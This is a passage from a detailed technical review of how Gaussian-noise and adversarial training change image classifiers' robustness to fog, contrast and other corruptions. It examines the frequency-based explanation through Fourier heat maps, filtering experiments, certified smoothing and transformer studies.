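Their results cannot support that conclusion, because they tested on the saved files, as Hendrycks and Dietterich advise for reproducibility, and on those files training with noise on every picture also appeared to do almost no harm. The fairest comparison is between the two InceptionV3 networks. Theirs gained 1 point on fog and 2 on contrast, while the one trained with noise on every picture stayed level. Clean pictures may have helped a little, but the networks also differed in other ways, such as their starting points. Settling the question would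 require an in-memory test of a network trained on the half-clean mixture.

CIFAR-10-C avoids the compression problem, but the evidence there is incomplete. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports an average accuracy of 80.5% when all training pictures have Gaussian noise and 85.0% when half are clean. It also reports that accuracy on fog and contrast fell under every method in its main comparison, including Gaussian noise. That finding probably applies to networks trained with noise on every picture, because the paper introduces the half-clean mixture only after that comparison, as a remedy for overfitting to one noise strength. The mixture's higher average doesn't show whether it also reduces accuracy on fog and contrast, since large gains on noise could outweigh those losses.

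The closest evidence I recall comes from Patch Gaussian, Lopes and colleagues' method of adding noise to one square of each picture. Compared with clean training, it lowered ResNet-50's error by a relative 2% on fog and 4% on contrast, whereas noise over the whole picture had raised it. Cutout, which blanks out a square instead, slightly raised the error on both, so hiding part of the picture does not explain the difference. Leaving part of each picture clean thus seems to prevent the losses, even though the noise inside the square was up to ten times as strong. However, the improvements are small, since 2% of an error rate of around 40% is less than one percentage point. Clean areas within a picture may also work differently from clean pictures within a batch.

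A wider mixture of corruptions can prevent the losses too. When Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption except contrast reduction, accuracy on reduced-contrast images rose from 82.3% to 90.2%, even though the mixture included several types of noise. But the mixture also included fog, which reduces contrast, so the networks had trained on some low-contrast images. The result is therefore more a test of training on related corruptions than of adding clean images.

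### Adversarial training

Training on adversarial noise instead of random noise also harms accuracy on fog and contrast, and the losses on ImageNet can be large. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with added denoising layers scored 4.6% on fog and 9.3% on contrast, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for an ordinary ResNet-152. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did about as badly. These figures come from the saved, compressed image files, so compression does not hide losses of this size. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error from 66% to 118% of AlexNet's on fog, and from 71% to 111% on contrast. Its error on clean pictures also almost doubled, from 23.9% to 46.2%, so part of the damage was general.

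Adversarial training sometimes does less harm than Gaussian-noise training. On the strongest contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained network in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* scored 55.3%, while the network trained on noise with sigma up to 0.1 scored 19.4%. On the strongest fog, they scored 44.2% and 38.0%. Accuracy also depends on how much adversarial training can change each pixel. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports an average of 82.7% on CIFAR-10-C when each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, and 73.8%, slightly below clean training, when the limit was 8/255. Even with the limit tuned for the benchmark, adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

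## The frequency explanation of the gains and losses

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven effects of Gaussian-noise training in terms of spatial frequency. Fine texture and sharp edges have high frequencies, and broad areas of light and shade have low ones. They claim that noise training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise obscures, and more on broad shading, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Their experiments support much of this, but some later measurements do not fit it well.

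### Pictures as sums of waves

The explanation depends on the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of striped waves instead of a grid of pixels. Take one colour channel of a picture N pixels wide and N pixels high, with brightness X[x, y] at column x and row y. The transform is

F[u, v] = Σ X[x, y] · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixels. F[u, v] measures how much of the picture consists of a wave with u cycles across and v cycles down. It is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, gives the position of the stripes. F[0, 0] is the sum of all the pixel values, so it records only the average brightness. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the fastest wave has 16 cycles and alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Adding all the waves together restores the original picture exactly.

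The energy of a wave is the square of its size. In natural pictures, most of the energy is at low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) describes the decline at higher frequencies as a power law with an exponent of about 2. If that applies to energy, a wave with 16 cycles has on average about 1/256 the energy of a wave with one cycle.

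Gaussian noise, by contrast, has the same expected energy at every frequency, because each pixel gets its own random value. Noise with 1% of the picture's energy at one cycle would have more than twice the picture's energy at 16 cycles. It can therefore obscure the finest detail while barely affecting the broad shading. Yin and colleagues call it a high-frequency corruption, even though its energy is spread evenly, because they use "high" and "low" relative to natural pictures.

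### Which frequencies a corruption changes

Yin and colleagues measured the frequency content of each corruption by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference, C(X) − X. They averaged the result over the CIFAR-10 validation images, with every corruption at severity 3. For noise corruptions, the difference had much more high-frequency energy than natural images do. For many blurs, it also had a larger share of high-frequency energy, because blurring removes or changes fine detail. For fog and contrast reduction, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies.

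Contrast reduction turns a picture X into m + c(X − m), where m is the average colour and c is the fraction of contrast that remains. The difference from the original is −(1 − c)(X − m), a fainter negative of the picture with its average removed. The energy of this difference is mostly at low frequencies only because the picture's is. Contrast reduction weakens fine detail by exactly the same proportion as broad shading, so it isn't low-frequency in the sense of leaving fine detail unchanged.

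Researchers also disagree about how to label some corruptions. Sun and colleagues call snow low-frequency, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, call it mid-frequency. Blur is the most confusing case. It mainly removes fine detail, so Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, classify Gaussian blur as high-frequency. Zhang and colleagues call it mid-frequency, and Gao and colleagues call it low-frequency, presumably because it leaves the low frequencies in the picture. A statement that a method helps with "low-frequency corruptions" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

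### A two-feature example

Networks can classify pictures using only low or only high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when only the lowest frequencies remained and the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour. It reached 50% with only high frequencies, in pictures so faint that the researchers had to amplify them to make anything visible. A network trained on ordinary pictures can use both kinds of information, and its training determines how much weight it gives each.

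A small invented example shows how noise could change those weights. Suppose that every picture has a label y, either +1 or −1, and that a classifier sees only two numbers:

- a low-frequency feature with mean 10y and variance 100
- a high-frequency feature with mean y and variance 0.25

The random errors are normal and independent. For y = +1, the low-frequency feature has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, and using it alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The high-frequency feature has a mean of only 1, but its variance is 0.25, and it gives 97.7% alone. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features. The best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/0.25 = 4. The low-frequency feature then contributes 1 to the average sum and the high-frequency feature contributes 4, or 80% of the signal.

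Adding training noise of variance 4 to both features raises the low-frequency variance only slightly, from 100 to 104, but raises the high-frequency variance from 0.25 to 4.25. The best weights become about 0.096 and 0.235, and the high-frequency share of the signal drops to about 20%.

Each classifier's accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the ratio of the total's average to its standard deviation. For the clean-trained classifier on clean data, that ratio is 5/√5, or about 2.24, which gives an accuracy of 98.7%. The table gives the other accuracies in per cent.

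| Test data | Clean-trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.7 | 89.2 |
| Noise of variance 4 on both features | 72.6 | 86.3 |
| Variance of 300 added to the low-frequency feature | 96.1 | 73.3 |

Noise training gains almost 14 points under noise and loses almost 23 when something disturbs the low-frequency feature. Neither the noise-trained classifier nor the clean-trained one was trained on that disturbance, but the clean-trained one is barely affected because it gives the low-frequency feature so little weight.

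The last row resembles the cloud layer in fog, which adds a slowly varying pattern to the picture. It does not resemble contrast reduction, which would shrink both features by the same factor. That never changes the sign of the total, so neither classifier would be affected. Explaining the loss on contrast therefore requires a further assumption. Noise training may teach a network to ignore faint variation, and at low contrast all the variation is faint.

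Unlike this classifier, a deep network could also respond differently to noisy and clean inputs, for example by estimating how grainy a picture is and using fine detail only when the grain is light. A classifier that switched between the two sets of weights would reach 98.7% on clean data and 86.3% under noise. Real networks may do some of this. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network lost only 2.6 points on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 9.5 points in the example, though the numbers in the example are arbitrary. Only experiments can show whether a trained network actually relies more on low frequencies.

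### Adding one wave at a time

The first of Yin and colleagues' tests uses *Fourier heat maps*. They add a single wave to every test picture, measure the error, and repeat this for each frequency and direction. The altered picture is

X + r · v · U[i, j]

where U[i, j] is a wave with a total size of 1, v is the size of the change, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Each error becomes one coloured point in a square chart, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

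The changes to the images had a size of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet and altered each colour channel separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a typical change per pixel of about 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 chart averages results over 1,000 test pictures. The ImageNet chart uses the whole validation set but shows only the central 63 by 63 frequencies.

The clean-trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian-noise training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, and adversarial training did the same on CIFAR-10. At the lowest frequencies, shown in the very centre of the charts, the clean-trained networks did better. Yin and colleagues describe this weakness of the noise-trained network as "subtle but distinct".

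To make a heat map, the experimenter adds a wave of a chosen frequency to the picture and changes nothing else. The map is therefore good evidence of which disturbances a network tolerates, but weaker evidence of which parts of an undisturbed picture it uses. The waves are also equally strong at every frequency, while natural pictures are much weaker at high ones. A wave that is weak compared with the broad shading can be much stronger than the fine texture, so some of the clean-trained network's sensitivity to high frequencies comes from the design of the test.

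Larger waves can make even ordinary networks misclassify images at fairly low frequencies. Some waves of size 24 brought ImageNet accuracy below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. At size 40, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the chart.

### Noise limited to a band

The second test replaced the single wave with a random mixture of waves from a limited band. For each channel of each CIFAR-10 test picture, Yin and colleagues drew Gaussian noise, filtered it to keep a square of low or high frequencies, and rescaled it to a size of 8, so the total strength was the same however wide the band was.

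The clean-trained network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the low-frequency band was three frequencies wide. A band that narrow contains only a shift in overall brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction. The other two networks did far better than the clean-trained network against high-frequency noise.

This demonstrates the low-frequency weakness more clearly than the heat maps do, and it is also an intervention. But it shows the weakness only in a very narrow frequency band. Disturbances this smooth resemble uneven lighting or a thick bank of cloud more than the patchier parts of a fog pattern.

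### Filters in front of the network

In the third test, Yin and colleagues trained networks with a fixed filter in front that removed some frequencies from every training and test picture. The low-pass filter kept the lowest 15 of 32 frequencies in each direction on CIFAR-10 and the lowest 45 of 224 on ImageNet. The high-pass filter removed only the lowest frequency in each direction.

The table gives the change in accuracy compared with an unfiltered network, in percentage points, averaged over the five severities.

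| Tested on | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | −3.9 | −2.5 | −5.4 | −1.2 |
| Fog | −8.1 | −1.9 | −16.8 | +7.4 |
| Contrast reduction | −13.1 | −4.2 | −9.8 | +4.6 |
| Brightness | −5.0 | −2.2 | −7.6 | −0.5 |
| Shot noise | +6.7 | −14.0 | +6.0 | −4.6 |
| Impulse noise | +5.7 | −18.1 | +5.3 | −4.7 |
| Glass blur | +30.9 | −9.4 | +18.1 | −7.3 |
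| Zoom blur | +9.4 | −15.3 | +5.1 | −8.4 |
| Pixelation | +18.4 | −10.8 | +9.6 | −5.9 |
| JPEG compression | +4.0 | −16.1 | −9.4 | −2.4 |

Forcing a network to use low frequencies made it perform worse on fog and contrast, as the explanation predicts. The high-pass results on ImageNet are stronger evidence, because removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy on those two corruptions and lowered it on the other ten tested. Yin and colleagues write that the high-pass filter made performance worse on every corruption. This is true of their CIFAR-10 results, but they overlook the ImageNet support for their hypothesis.

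The filters explain the gains on noise less well. The low-pass network gained about 6 points on shot noise on both datasets, compared with about 25 from noise training. Gaussian noise is spread evenly across frequencies, so only about 22% of its energy passes the CIFAR-10 filter and 4% passes the ImageNet filter, but the low-pass network gained only 4 points on Gaussian noise in ImageNet. Ignoring fine detail can therefore account for only part of the gains from noise training. The rest probably comes from learning to cope with noise at the frequencies the network still uses.

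The order reverses for glass blur. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter gained 31 points and noise training gained 24, and on ImageNet the gains were 18 and 10. Glass blur destroys fine detail, so a network that never receives that detail loses little.

These experiments directly control which frequencies the network receives, so they are good evidence that depending on low frequencies can cause losses on fog and contrast. They do not prove that this dependence caused the noise-trained network's losses, because that network received every frequency and could have changed in other ways.

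### Plotting the gains against frequency

Yin and colleagues also checked whether frequency content predicts the size of the gains across CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption they calculated the high-frequency share of its energy,

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where H is a high-pass filter that keeps 27 of the 32 frequencies in each direction and the double bars denote size. They averaged this over the validation pictures and all five severities. The definition of "high" is generous, because the filter removes only waves with two or fewer cycles in at least one direction. About 71% of the energy of evenly spread noise counts as high-frequency.

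They then plotted the change in accuracy against this share and fitted a straight line for each kind of training. The lines for Gaussian noise, adversarial training and the low-pass filter sloped upwards. These kinds of training raised accuracy on corruptions with a large high-frequency share and lowered it on those with a small one.

Unlike the other tests, this one only correlates two quantities, and the corruptions differ in much more than frequency. For example, they differ in room for improvement, which was greatest on impulse noise and glass blur. Across the 15 corruptions, the clean-trained network's accuracy has a correlation of about −0.8 with the change from noise training, calculated from the published averages. Some negative correlation is expected, because the change is measured from that same accuracy. But a line through the gains could slope upwards partly because clean-trained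 networks happen to be least accurate on the high-frequency corruptions in this benchmark.

Having little room for improvement can explain a small gain, but not losses as large as those on fog and contrast reduction. Accuracy on brightness barely fell, although the clean-trained network had even less room to improve there. Frequency content explains the two large losses better than it explains the ranking of the gains. Its predictions are limited even for the losses, since training on random noise with the same frequency content as fog lowered accuracy on fog.

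### Networks trained for certified robustness

Further evidence of weakness at low frequencies comes from networks that train on much stronger Gaussian noise for another purpose. *Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee against adversarial changes. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change to the picture smaller than the *certified radius* can alter the result. The radius is

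σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.32. The guarantee is only useful if the network can classify pictures with that much noise, so it trains on noise of the same strength.

Sun and colleagues trained such networks with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, then measured their average certified radius on the 15 main corruptions, which they grouped by frequency content. A wrong answer counts as a radius of zero, so the average reflects both accuracy and confidence.

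| Test pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency group (noises, pixelation, JPEG) | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle group (blurs, elastic stretching) | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency group (brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast) | 0.301 | 0.155 |

Among the low-frequency corruptions on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.187 on fog and 0.137 on contrast, but 0.439 on brightness, almost as high as on clean images. The weakness is therefore concentrated in fog and contrast, as it is in ordinary noise-trained networks.

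They also made heat maps with waves of size 4, recording the certified radius instead of the error. The radius was always below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and higher towards the edges of the maps. SmoothAdv and MACER, two more elaborate training methods that also use Gaussian noise, produced the same pattern. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training.

These results agree with the frequency explanation, but the certification method would produce some of the same pattern even without any preference for low frequencies. It adds strong noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25, to every corrupted picture. This noise hides much more of a picture that contrast reduction has already made faint. Gaussian noise already in the picture makes little difference, because even the strongest in CIFAR-10-C, with a standard deviation of 0.10, raises the total to only about 0.27.

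Sun and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too hard, because the best networks without certification stay accurate on them. That accuracy shows that the corrupted images are recognisable, but those networks did not have to classify them under added noise. A fairer comparison would add the same noise to the corrupted images and test networks with different frequency preferences on them.

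The proposed remedy, FourierMix, randomly alters the strength and phase of waves at all frequencies during training and mixes the result with shifted or rotated pictures. It raised the average radius from 0.187 to 0.220 on fog and from 0.137 to 0.160 on contrast. AugMix, which does not work on frequencies directly, reached 0.216 and 0.159, so the benefit may come from more varied training images in general. Adding a training term that rewards consistent answers raised FourierMix's average radius to 0.275 on fog and 0.220 on contrast.

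### Does noise training really increase reliance on broad shading?

A more direct measurement shows a weaker effect than the frequency explanation suggests. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would change a network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. They then took the Fourier transform of these sensitivities to find the share in each frequency band. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset. Training with Gaussian noise (sigma 0.1) shifted sensitivity only slightly toward low frequencies.

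They also trained networks with an added penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies. This changes a network's frequency preference without exposing it to noise, whereas noise training does both at once. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes, with corruptions at severity 2. "Low frequencies only" means that a filter removed everything above 20 cycles.

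| Training | Clean pictures | Low frequencies only | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 54.2 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Low-frequency penalty | 84.4 | 67.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 54.3 | 13.7 | 18.5 |

The noise-trained network did 17 points worse than the standard network on the filtered pictures, which contained little but broad shading. If it had come to depend on broad shading, it should have done well on them. The network with the penalty did best on the filtered pictures, but it did only about as well as the standard network on fog and contrast. With a penalty twice as strong, it even gained 2 points on fog and 6 on contrast.

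On CIFAR-10, noise training helped a little with filtered pictures. With frequencies above 7 cycles removed, the standard network scored 24.9%, the noise-trained one 32.4%, the adversarially trained one 76.1% and the one with the penalty 84.4%. Krishnamachari and colleagues also cut pictures into four squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall layout but keeps local detail. The noise-trained network still scored 62.9%, close to the standard network's 66.5%, so it apparently still used mostly local features. The penalty lowered the score to 43.2%.

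These findings are consistent with the heat maps if a network can be sensitive to low-frequency disturbances without being good at recognising pictures from their low frequencies. The sensitivity seems well established for noise-trained networks, while the evidence that they recognise pictures well from low frequencies is mixed. Yin and colleagues used noise up to four times as strong on ImageNet, so their networks may have shifted further. But networks trained on weaker noise still lost almost 10 points on fog and 14 on contrast, and a slight shift in sensitivity does not explain losses of that size well.

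*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) also reports that controlling which frequencies a network is sensitive to affects its robustness to corruptions. Two papers from 2025 show that a preference for low frequencies does not necessarily protect against noise. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained networks to respond the same way to an image and a blurred copy of it. This helped with blur and pixelation but lowered accuracy on noise by 1.9%. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) used a standard penalty on large weights, which suppressed high-frequency patterns in the network. The network did better on low-resolution images and worse under Gaussian noise. The paper suggests this happened because noise also corrupts low frequencies and the network had no other features to rely on. Both results are consistent with the modest gains on noise from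 Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter.

### Transformers and recent tests

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, the heat maps vary between networks. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) used the same wave size of 15.7 on ImageNet and found that a standard transformer, ViT-B, was highly sensitive at high frequencies, much like a clean-trained ResNet-50. But in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), a larger transformer had a median error of 7.6% across the heat map, compared with 40.4% for a ResNet-50. The transformer had been pretrained on a larger dataset. A convolutional network that was also pretrained on a larger dataset had a median error of 16.4%, which suggests that the training data account for much of the difference.

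In the closest transformer counterpart to the noise-training experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, and fitted a simple classifier to their features for 100 ImageNet classes. One version was trained with Gaussian noise in a randomly placed square of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% on Gaussian noise. It also rose slightly on fog (38.4% to 40.2%) and contrast (45.8% to 47.8%), but fell by 1 or 2 points on defocus and Gaussian blur.

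Transformers may still face the trade-off, even though they showed no losses on fog and contrast. ResNet-50 also avoided the losses when noise was added to only part of each picture, and Zhang and colleagues derived their test set from ImageNet-C, whose saved files hide such losses. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer with noise over whole pictures without harming its clean accuracy, but they did not test it on fog or contrast. A proper replication would require training a transformer with noise over the whole picture and testing it on fog and contrast applied in memory.

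Zhang and colleagues' other experiment shows how hard it can be to infer a frequency preference from training data. They trained a network on shrunken pictures, which lack fine detail, for the first three-quarters of its training, and then on full-sized ones. Compared with standard training, this raised accuracy by almost 4 points on contrast and 1 point on fog, and lowered it by 1 to 3 points on the noise corruptions. They take this as a sign that the network relied more on high frequencies, although one might expect training on shrunken pictures to favour low ones. In the caption of their results table, they call the same effect a low-frequency bias, which contradicts the text.

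The evidence from transformers is stronger for adversarial training. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, before and after fine-tuning on adversarial noise. They applied the Fourier transform to the weights of the first layer and found that fine-tuning had strengthened its response to low frequencies and weakened its response to high ones. Moving only this layer from the fine-tuned model into the original raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 55%. This experiment intervened on the mechanism, which the tests of Gaussian-noise training did not do. However, Nie and colleagues did not examine whether the new first layer also causes losses on fog.

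Şirin and colleagues also tested the link between low frequencies and fog. They trained networks on pictures in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and fabrics, and found that the networks depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. Mild fog, at severity 1, reduced accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test pictures improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. Gaussian blur at the same severity had little effect on the original networks, as one would expect if they hardly used fine detail. Blur sometimes did more damage to the networks trained without the lowest frequencies, because they used the fine detail that blur destroys.

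Networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved differently in these tests. They used a more balanced range of frequencies, and mild fog had little effect on their performance. The effect of a low-frequency disturbance therefore depends on both what the classifier has to recognise and how it was trained.

Frequency may also be too coarse a description for some corruptions. *The Shape of Events* (2026) used all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to test a network trained to rely on edges. The network kept more of its accuracy than the baseline under even severe JPEG compression, but under pixelation it did so only at low severities. Stronger pixelation breaks edges into disconnected steps, and the network then fell behind the baseline. The paper's explanation is that damage to texture affects such a network less than damage to the continuity of outlines, which the energy at each frequency does not measure.

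## What frequency content does not predict

Yin and colleagues found that training on low-frequency noise did not help networks on fog. It should have helped if noise-trained networks do badly on fog because fog disturbs low frequencies.

They built random noise that has, on average, the same strength as fog at every frequency. The noise is

Σ ε[i, j] · U[i, j]

where each U[i, j] is a single wave of size 1 and each ε[i, j] is an independent, normally distributed random number with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is the typical strength of that wave in the corruption difference for fog (the foggy picture minus the original). They trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with this "fog noise" and tested it on the benchmark's fog. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

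| Fog severity | Clean-trained | Trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, by 5 points at the mildest and 28 at the strongest. The average fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, nearly as low as the 71.9% after Gaussian-noise training.

As intended, training on fog noise made the network more resistant to low-frequency waves than the clean-trained one, as measured in the Fourier heat maps. A network can therefore tolerate low-frequency disturbances and still do badly on fog. This also casts doubt on the idea that networks trained on Gaussian noise fail on fog because of their slight weakness to low-frequency waves.

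### What matching the spectrum leaves out

An average spectrum records the strength of each wave but not its phase, which determines how the waves combine into shapes, so a photograph and a random cloud-like pattern can have the same spectrum and look nothing alike. Fog noise has the same balance of broad and fine variation as fog, but its waves are independent of each other and of the picture.

It also leaves out fog's loss of contrast. If M is the cloud layer and k is the factor, below 1, by which the fog function scales down the result, the corruption difference for a picture X is

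k(X + M) − X = kM − (1 − k)X

The last term is a faint negative of the picture, just as in contrast reduction. Its energy counts towards the spectrum of fog, but fog noise replaces it with random blotches. If k is 0.5, fog halves the strength of every edge, whereas fog noise adds blotches and leaves the edges at full strength. Training on fog noise therefore doesn't expose a network to faded pictures.

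The fading affects all frequencies equally, so fog is not purely a low-frequency corruption. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from their training and test pictures of textures, accuracy under fog was still well below accuracy on clean pictures. They attribute this gap to the damage fog does at high frequencies. That damage is easy to miss in an average spectrum, where the low frequencies hold most of the energy.

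Yin and colleagues propose another reason for the failure. Because low frequencies dominate natural images, it may be easier for a network to learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones. Their evidence is that accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones.

This supports the idea that networks depend on low frequencies, but it does not show that this dependence made fog-noise training fail. Yin and colleagues also did not test the effect of phase or lost contrast. One way to separate the causes would be to train one network on only the cloud layer and another on only the scaling.

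Networks may also rely on low frequencies when higher ones are more useful. In Şirin and colleagues' texture pictures, higher frequencies were better clues to the class than the few low ones that the networks relied on. Removing those low frequencies from training and test pictures raised clean accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, the best improvement was 0.6%, little more than the variation between runs. Şirin and colleagues link the reliance on low frequencies to theoretical work in which networks learn simple features faster than complex ones, even when the simple features are less reliable.

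Two other papers suggest that a preference for broad shapes is not enough to handle faint or foggy pictures. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that networks with components modelled on human vision do very well on fog and contrast, where adversarially trained networks fail. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates how children's eyesight matures. When the researchers imitated the development of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision separately, contrast sensitivity contributed most to robustness against noise, blur, weather and compression. However, they trained only one network for each condition. Neither paper isolates the effect of fading in fog.

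### Training on waves of every frequency

A network can be robust to waves at all frequencies and still become less accurate on some corruptions. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added single waves of random frequency and direction to the edits that AugMix blends during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and averaged the results of four runs.

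Training on waves greatly reduced error on the waves themselves. On CIFAR-10, waves of size 2 caused an average error of 46% in the network with ordinary training, 28% in the AugMix network and 9% in the network trained on waves. For the most damaging single wave, the errors were 88%, 83% and 15%.

The benefit for ordinary corruptions was much smaller. Average error fell from AugMix's 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100-C. On the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, the network improved substantially on several noise and digital corruptions but lost some of AugMix's gains on contrast and impulse noise.

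Contrast reduction has mostly low-frequency energy, while much of impulse noise's energy is high-frequency, so a weakness in one frequency band cannot explain both losses. The loss on contrast may occur because fading adds no foreign pattern for the network to ignore. Soklaski and colleagues themselves ask whether resistance to waves in one band reliably indicates robustness to corruptions composed mainly of those waves.

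### Combining two specialised networks

Training on contrast changes can succeed where training on fog noise failed. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) used random contrast changes to fine-tune a network that had been trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes. The network's error fell on fog, frost, brightness and some types of noise, but rose on blur. Its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%.

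Saikia and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the fog-noise result, since both kinds of training mainly disturb low frequencies. The results are compatible if much of fog's difficulty comes from fading, because only contrast training includes faded images.

They then combined two ResNet-50s with different strengths. They fine-tuned the low-frequency specialist on contrast changes and the high-frequency specialist on Gaussian noise and slight Gaussian blur. The high-frequency specialist also trained with a penalty on uneven responses in its first layer:

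Σ ( |x[i, j+1] − x[i, j]| + |x[i+1, j] − x[i, j]| )

Here x is a map of one filter's responses across the picture. The sum is large when neighbouring responses differ, so the penalty favours smooth maps that fine grain does not disturb. In the 100-class experiments, adding this penalty to AugMix training reduced error on high-frequency corruptions but raised it on fog, contrast and brightness. Clean error also rose, from 11.8% to 14.8%. These results are good evidence for the frequency explanation because the same trade-off appeared without noise in training.

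The system classifies a picture by averaging the two networks' probabilities. In an invented example, the low-frequency specialist gives a foggy picture a 90% chance of being a dog, while the other network gives 30% to dog and 50% to cat. The average is 60% for dog and at most 30% for cat, so the system answers "dog", the more confident network's top choice.

The table compares this system with ordinary networks on full ImageNet. All were trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with altered settings. The last five columns give error as a percentage of AlexNet's, starting with the mean corruption error (mCE).

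| Classifier | Clean error (%) | mCE | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 24.2 | 53.6 | 54 | 48 | 46 | 50 |
| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 24.0 | 51.9 | 53 | 46 | 43 | 49 |
| Two specialists, averaged | 22.7 | 47.9 | 53 | 35 | 36 | 56 |

The specialists beat the ordinary pair on clean pictures and on average over the corruptions. Their mCE overstates how well they generalise, because Gaussian noise and contrast changes were in their training. They improved on some corruptions outside their training, including frost (55 to 50) and glass blur (63 to 55). They did no better on fog and got worse on motion and zoom blur. On crops from real road photographs, their error fell from 19.0% to 17.7% in fog and from 13.5% to 10.6% in snow.

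These results suggest that a classifier can improve on noise without getting worse on fog. The evidence on fog is weaker than it looks, though, because Saikia and colleagues used the saved JPEG files of ImageNet-C, where much of the harm that noise training does to fog accuracy does not show up.

Keeping the two frequency ranges in separate networks also helped little. With 100 classes, a pair of AugMix networks had an average corruption error of 39.1%. When both networks trained on noise, blur and contrast changes, the error fell to 29.0%. Training one network on noise and blur and the other on contrast changes lowered it only to 28.4%, and clean error rose from 11.0% to 11.4%. The smoothness penalty lowered corruption error to 25.9%, with a clean error of 11.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on more types of corruption, which a single network can also do.

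### Similarity as a rival predictor

Another approach predicts robustness from how closely the training images resemble the corrupted test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured this resemblance in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* using the internal features of a network trained only on clean images with standard crops and flips.

Let g(x) be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for picture x. An alteration t, which can be a training edit or a test corruption, has the average effect

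f(t) = average over pictures of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Two alterations are similar if they shift the features in nearly the same way. The *minimal sample distance* between a training scheme and a corruption is

min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

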